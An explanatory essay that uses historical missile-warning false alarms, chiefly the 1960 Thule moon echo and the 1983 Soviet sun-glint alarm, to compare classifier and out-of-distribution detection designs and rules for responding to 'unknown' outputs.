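Suppose engineers train a two-class softmax classifier on folded range and closing speed. In their invented data, missiles average 2,500 km and 5 km/s, and the harmless objects are satellites that average 2,500 km and 7 km/s. Both groups have standard deviations of 1,000 km and 1 km/s. Range does nothing to separate the classes, and the best classifier has a logit gap of

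m − h = 2 × (6 − speed)

An average missile gets a gap of 2, or "missile, 88 percent", while the moon gets a gap of 11.8, or "missile, 99.999 percent". The moon scores higher because slower objects in the training data are more likely to be missiles, and the fitted rule extends this pattern to the moon, which is slower than all of them.

Meteor trails and the northern lights also return radar echoes, many of them slow-moving. If engineers added a group of these to the archive's harmless examples, with an average speed of 0.2 km/s and the same spread, a network flexible enough to fit both harmless groups would instead label the moon "harmless, 99.999 percent". The expanded archive is perhaps more realistic, because the Air Force had asked for a system that rejected such echoes. Like the first version, this classifier cannot output "unknown", and its label would be right only because the moon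 happens to move at about the same speed as the added echoes.

### Adding a distance score

The detector can also use range and speed to calculate a track's Mahalanobis distance from the nearest group of training tracks. A threshold of 6 accepts 95 percent of familiar tracks.

| Range and speed received | Harmless examples | Classifier's output | Squared distance | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
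| 1,332 km, 0.1 km/s | satellites | missile, 99.999% | 25.4 | yes |
| 1,332 km, 0.1 km/s | satellites and slow echoes | harmless, 99.999% | 1.4 | no |
| 1,332 km, 4 km/s | satellites | missile, 98% | 2.4 | no |

The score flags the moon only if the detector receives the moon's speed and the archive contains nothing similarly slow. In the last row, the receiver has replaced that speed with a missile's.

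That could happen before any learned software is involved. Stone and Banner's *Radars for the Detection and Tracking of Ballistic Missiles, Satellites, and Planets*, a history of work at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, describes the bank of filters that measured Doppler shifts, each responding to a narrow band of frequencies. On the laboratory's prototype, a "greatest of" circuit picked the filter with the largest signal. Like a softmax classifier, it could select only from the options its designers supplied. An earlier radar in Turkey used just 18 of 100 possible filters, enough to cover the expected speeds.

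Suppose a radar's filters cover only 4 to 8 km/s. A weak echo at 0.1 km/s would disappear, but a very strong one could leak into the lowest filter, and the detector would receive a speed of 4 km/s. The moon would then look like a slightly slow missile at an ordinary range, and no score computed from only that speed and range could reveal the error. The memoir *BMEWS* remarks that the moon's Doppler readings did not fit a real threat, which suggests that this did not happen at Thule.

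### Keeping delay, strength and duration

A third design also keeps the echo's full delay, its strength and its duration. Each can show that the moon is unusual, but some do so more reliably than others.

Strength is the least dependable. An echo weakens with the fourth power of distance, because the signal spreads out on the way there and again on the way back. Engineers can correct for this to estimate an object's radar cross-section, which is roughly how large it looks to the radar. If the moon reflects 7 percent of the energy that reaches it, an assumed but typical value, and the beam covers all of it, its cross-section is about 660 billion square meters. But the correction uses the false range:

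| Apparent range of the moon | Apparent cross-section |
|---|---|
| 500 km | 2 square meters |
| 1,332 km | 96 square meters |
| 4,800 km | 16,000 square meters |

Stone and Banner report that the Lincoln Laboratory prototype had to detect an object of one square meter at more than 4,800 km. The moon would look thousands of times too large on a night when its range folded to 4,800 km, but like an ordinary target on a night when it folded to 500 km.

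Duration doesn't depend on folding. ARMSNET gives a pulse length of 2 milliseconds, and a missile's echo lasts about as long. The edge of the moon's disk is 1,737 km farther away than the nearest point, so its echo arrives 11.6 milliseconds later and the whole echo can last 13.6 milliseconds, although the last part is faint. The moon also stays in view for much longer. A missile 2,000 km away that climbs at 3 km/s crosses a fan one degree high in 12 seconds. At Thule's latitude the moon climbs at most 3.4 degrees an hour, so it would take more than a quarter of an hour to cross the same fan. Software that examined each sweep of the beam separately couldn't use this difference in time in view.

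The full delay is the clearest measurement because it gives the moon's true distance, which is 382 standard deviations from the average of the same training ranges as before. A distance score would flag it at almost any threshold. Without such a score, the classifier would still name a class. If a programmer had limited every range to the 5,552 km maximum, a common precaution against bad data, the moon would appear only three standard deviations from the average.

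A network can also discard information the receiver recorded. Missiles and satellites both return short echoes, so training on them gives a classifier no reason to represent duration. The moon's long echo could then produce the same features as a short one, a problem called feature collapse, and a score computed from those features could miss it. Engineers can avoid this by also computing the score from the raw measurements.

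Identical pulses don't reveal an echo's full delay, so the radar itself has to vary them, for instance by changing the pulse rate. At 28 pulses a second instead of 27, the moon's apparent range jumps from 1,332 to 4,306 km, while a real object at 1,332 km still appears at 1,332 km. A detector that received both readings could flag the moon because its two ranges disagree.

The engineers of 1961 changed the radar's frequency instead. Stone and Banner write that a Lincoln Laboratory team proposed switching about every two seconds, less than the moon's echo takes to return. A missile's echo returns within 37 milliseconds, nearly always while the receiver is still listening on the same frequency, but the moon's returns after the receiver has switched. The radar needs to rotate through at least three frequencies, because with only two, 28 percent of the moon's echoes would return after the first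 frequency had come back into use. McManus remembers the device as the "Moon Gater", credits it to engineers at the contractor RCA, and puts the interval at a second and a half. Technicians turned it on when they expected moonrise in a sector, and it left the receivers slightly out of tune. Unlike an OOD score, it removed the echoes without flagging them as unusual.

### Requiring a ballistic path

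The fourth design also tests whether an object could be a missile in free flight. The computers at Thule forecast impacts from two measurements, one in the lower fan and, according to Electronics World, another "seconds later" in the upper fan.

At a false range of 1,332 km, the moon appears to be 217 km above the ground in the lower fan and 295 km above it in the upper. Ray says the two detections are 20 minutes apart. An object 217 km up moving at only 0.1 km/s would fall to the ground in less than four minutes, so no ballistic path connects the two positions. The detector would report an object with no possible impact point, which it should label "unknown" whatever the classifier's output. It could do this before the 20 minutes had passed. Even a missile 5,000 km away climbing at 2 km/s reaches the upper fan within two and a half minutes of crossing the lower one, so a longer gap is evidence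 against a missile.

Ray's 20 minutes are surprisingly short, because at 3.4 degrees an hour the moon needs at least an hour to climb from the lower fan to the upper. The echo was so strong that the upper fan may have picked it up early, through the edge of its beam. This could make the path check fail, because if both fans registered the moon at nearly the same time, the computer might pair the echoes and calculate a rapid climb. A rise from 217 to 295 km in 26 seconds is 3 km/s, which is plausible for a missile.

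Stone and Banner mention a check of this sort, a "low-perigee test" proposed by RCA, which eliminated most but not all of the false alarms from the moon. They don't describe how it worked. Perigee is the point of an orbit closest to the earth's center, and a missile's path also has one if it is continued underground as an ellipse. For an efficient flight of 9,000 km, this point is about 2,800 km from the center. For an object at 217 km that moves sideways at 0.1 km/s, it is less than 1 km from the center, because the object drops almost straight down. A computer could reject such paths as far too steep. Moon echoes with a wrong speed or a wrong pairing would pass, which may be why some false alarms remained.

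| Design | Would it probably flag the moon? | What could hide the moon |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax on folded range and speed | no | it has no output for "unknown" |
| The same with a distance score | only if speed survives | slow echoes in the training data, or a false speed |
| Full delay, strength and duration | yes | clipped delays, or features that ignore them |
| The same with a path check | yes | echoes wrongly paired between the fans |

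The added measurements matter more here than the choice of score. A simple distance score easily flags the moon if it receives the full delay, but no available score can recover a delay that the receiver has discarded. The path check also needs no examples of what it rejects, like the check for methane plumes.

### Sunlight on clouds, 1983

Infrared satellites caused the Soviet false alarm of 26 September 1983, and engineers had anticipated the source of the error in general terms. Forden, in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, explains that the satellites watched the edge of the earth, where a missile five or ten miles up would stand out against black space. At that angle, light from clouds and snow passes through a lot of air, which weakens it. But shortly after midnight Moscow time, the sun, a satellite and the American missile fields lined up so that high clouds reflected as much sunlight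 as possible toward the sensor.

In 1961, ODDR&E had already named clouds as a main difficulty for the infrared satellites that the United States was planning. But the Soviet system had entered service only the year before this alignment, which Forden thinks may have been the first of its kind since then. A detector trained on images from that period would have had many examples of clouds, but perhaps none so bright. Wright makes a similar point about American systems, which may still face events too rare to have happened yet.

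A two-class classifier that relied on brightness would probably have labeled the reflection "missile", because the brightest spots in its training data would mostly have been rocket plumes. A distance score could have flagged a reflection brighter than any plume, unless the sensor saturated. A sensor whose scale ends at 255 would record a plume of 250 as 250 and a reflection of 2,000 as 255, so the two would look almost equally bright.

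Tracking how the light moved and changed would have been more useful, because a rocket plume climbs, moves sideways and goes out when the engine stops, while a reflection stays with its cloud and changes with the angle of the sun. The two might also differ in relative brightness across several infrared bands. Tracking the path would have required a series of images or a second viewpoint. The Soviet Union apparently later added satellites in a different orbit to provide the second viewpoint, so that at least one satellite would always be free of sun glint.

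Several detections of the same reflection add little evidence. Suppose a detector gives each of five bright spots an 80 percent probability of being a missile, which is odds of 4 to 1. If software treats the spots as independent evidence of an attack, it multiplies the odds to 1,024 to 1, or 99.9 percent, but that calculation is invalid if the spots share a cause. Petrov, the duty officer in 1983, correctly dismissed the warning partly because he thought five missiles were too few for an attack. The same reasoning would have been dangerous with the moon, which by McManus's account produced thousands of warnings, enough to look like a real attack.

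### Fifty unknowns a day

A score that flags the moon also flags familiar objects. As calculated earlier, a station with 1,000 familiar tracks a day and a threshold that accepts 95 percent of them would produce 50 needless flags a day, or about one every half hour. If each took ten minutes to check, operators would spend more than eight hours a day on them. If something unfamiliar appeared once a month, it would account for about one flag in 1,500.

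Real operators have worked with poor alarms. The Distant Early Warning (DEW) Line was a chain of radars across the American Arctic, built in the 1950s to detect Soviet bombers. Its two main types of radar had automatic alarms that alerted crews by sound and light. Wainstein and colleagues report a test of the line from 1 May to 2 September 1958, in which American bombers and tanker aircraft crossed it on 73 flights. The main search radar, the FPS-19, missed none of them. But it also produced about 9,750 alarms, of which the evaluators judged only 14 percent genuine. They suspected that clouds, ice floes and electronic interference, among other things, had caused the rest.

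That is about 67 false alarms a day, but the line's main section had 57 sites, so a single crew would have had only one or two a day. The FPS-23, a second radar meant to catch low-flying aircraft, at times gave as many as four false alarms a minute, and operators lost confidence in it. Fifty unknowns a day at one station would fall between these two cases, but the share of useful flags would be far lower than the FPS-19's 14 percent, and operators could go for weeks without a useful one.

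The test also showed how such a failure might spread. Some operators reported nothing, and headquarters learned of the aircraft they ignored only because other operators reported them. A station watching its part of the sky alone would have had no such backup. Wainstein and colleagues call the silent operators lax and don't connect their silence with the false alarms.

The measurements determine how far a stricter threshold can reduce the number of flags. In the toy example with only satellites as harmless objects, the moon's squared distance was 25.4. A threshold of 13.8 still flags it and wrongly flags only one familiar track a day. A threshold of 25 would wrongly flag about one every nine months if familiar tracks followed a bell curve exactly, which real ones seldom do at the extremes. With the full delay, the moon would exceed the threshold even if it were raised or lowered by a large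 factor, though a less unusual object might not.

### Attack, harmless or a second look

The meaning of "unknown" also depends on the response to it. One possible rule is to treat every "unknown" as an attack. At 50 flags a day, this is absurd for missiles, which nobody can recall after launch. It was less absurd for the bombers of 1960, because they could take off on an uncertain warning and return if it proved false, as ODDR&E and Wainstein and colleagues both stress. Even so, crews could not have scrambled every half hour, and each take-off might have alarmed the other side.

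The opposite rule treats every unknown as harmless, including a new missile, which is as unfamiliar to the detector as the moon. Like a program that always reports "no attack", it would nearly always be right. If an attack with an unfamiliar missile occurred once in 100 years and set off one flag, the rule would be wrong once in about 1.8 million flags, but that error would be missing the attack the station exists to detect. Uber's test car in Tempe followed a similar rule when it treated an unidentified object as stationary.

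A third possibility is to take another measurement whenever the detector outputs "unknown". Thule could have done this with a tracking radar, which it still lacked in 1960. According to ODDR&E, the tracking radar could predict an impact point to within a few miles instead of a few hundred, but could follow only a few objects at a time. It could have handled fifty flags spread over a day, but not thousands of moon echoes in a few minutes, unless the software first recognized that they came from one direction and probably had one cause.

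The same radar can also provide the second look. In Stone and Banner's account, which dates the moon alarm to 6 September instead of 5 October, an Air Force captain at Thule switched off the transmitter in the sector that was producing the alarms. The echoes stopped, which shows that they were reflections of the radar's own signal and not outside interference. He inferred that they came from the moon. The delay would have identified the moon, since its echoes continue for 2.56 seconds after the transmitter goes off, while a missile's continue for less than 0.04 seconds. A learned detector could request this test automatically, though the test would leave a short gap in coverage.

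A different kind of sensor is less likely to make the same mistake. The National Security Archive notes that American infrared satellites gave 25 to 30 minutes of warning and could help distinguish a missile test from an attack by the number and path of the launches. Forden describes officers making such a check in 1979, after someone mistakenly loaded a realistic training tape into the American warning computers. The displays showed a massive Soviet attack, and at least ten fighters took off. Within minutes, officers looked at the raw satellite data, consulted the radar stations and found no missiles.

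An OOD score would probably not have caught this error. The tape's makers imitated an attack as closely as they could, and engineers who lack real attacks would train a detector on similar simulations, so the input would have been familiar to it. In June 1980, by contrast, a faulty computer chip made the displays show two missiles, then none, then 200, and command posts received different numbers. A simple consistency check would have flagged those displays. Officers again found no sign of an attack in the raw data.

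Asking for a second measurement takes time. ODDR&E estimated that the BMEWS stations would give between 10 and 40 minutes of warning, depending on the site and the missile's flight, so a two-minute check would use a fifth of the shortest warning. Still, asking for a second measurement is the only one of the three rules that can treat the moon and a new missile differently. An infrared satellite can detect the rocket plume from a missile launch even if nobody has seen that type of missile before, and the moon gives off no plume.

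The second look fails when the new weapon also defeats the check. Wainstein and colleagues point out that orbital weapons, which the Soviet Union began testing in the late 1960s, could bypass the BMEWS radars. A weapon in orbit has no impact point until a braking rocket brings it down. A detector that requires a ballistic path would reject the weapon for the same reason it rejects the moon, and a classifier trained on satellites would probably label it "harmless". An infrared satellite would detect the launch, but it might look like the launch of an ordinary satellite.
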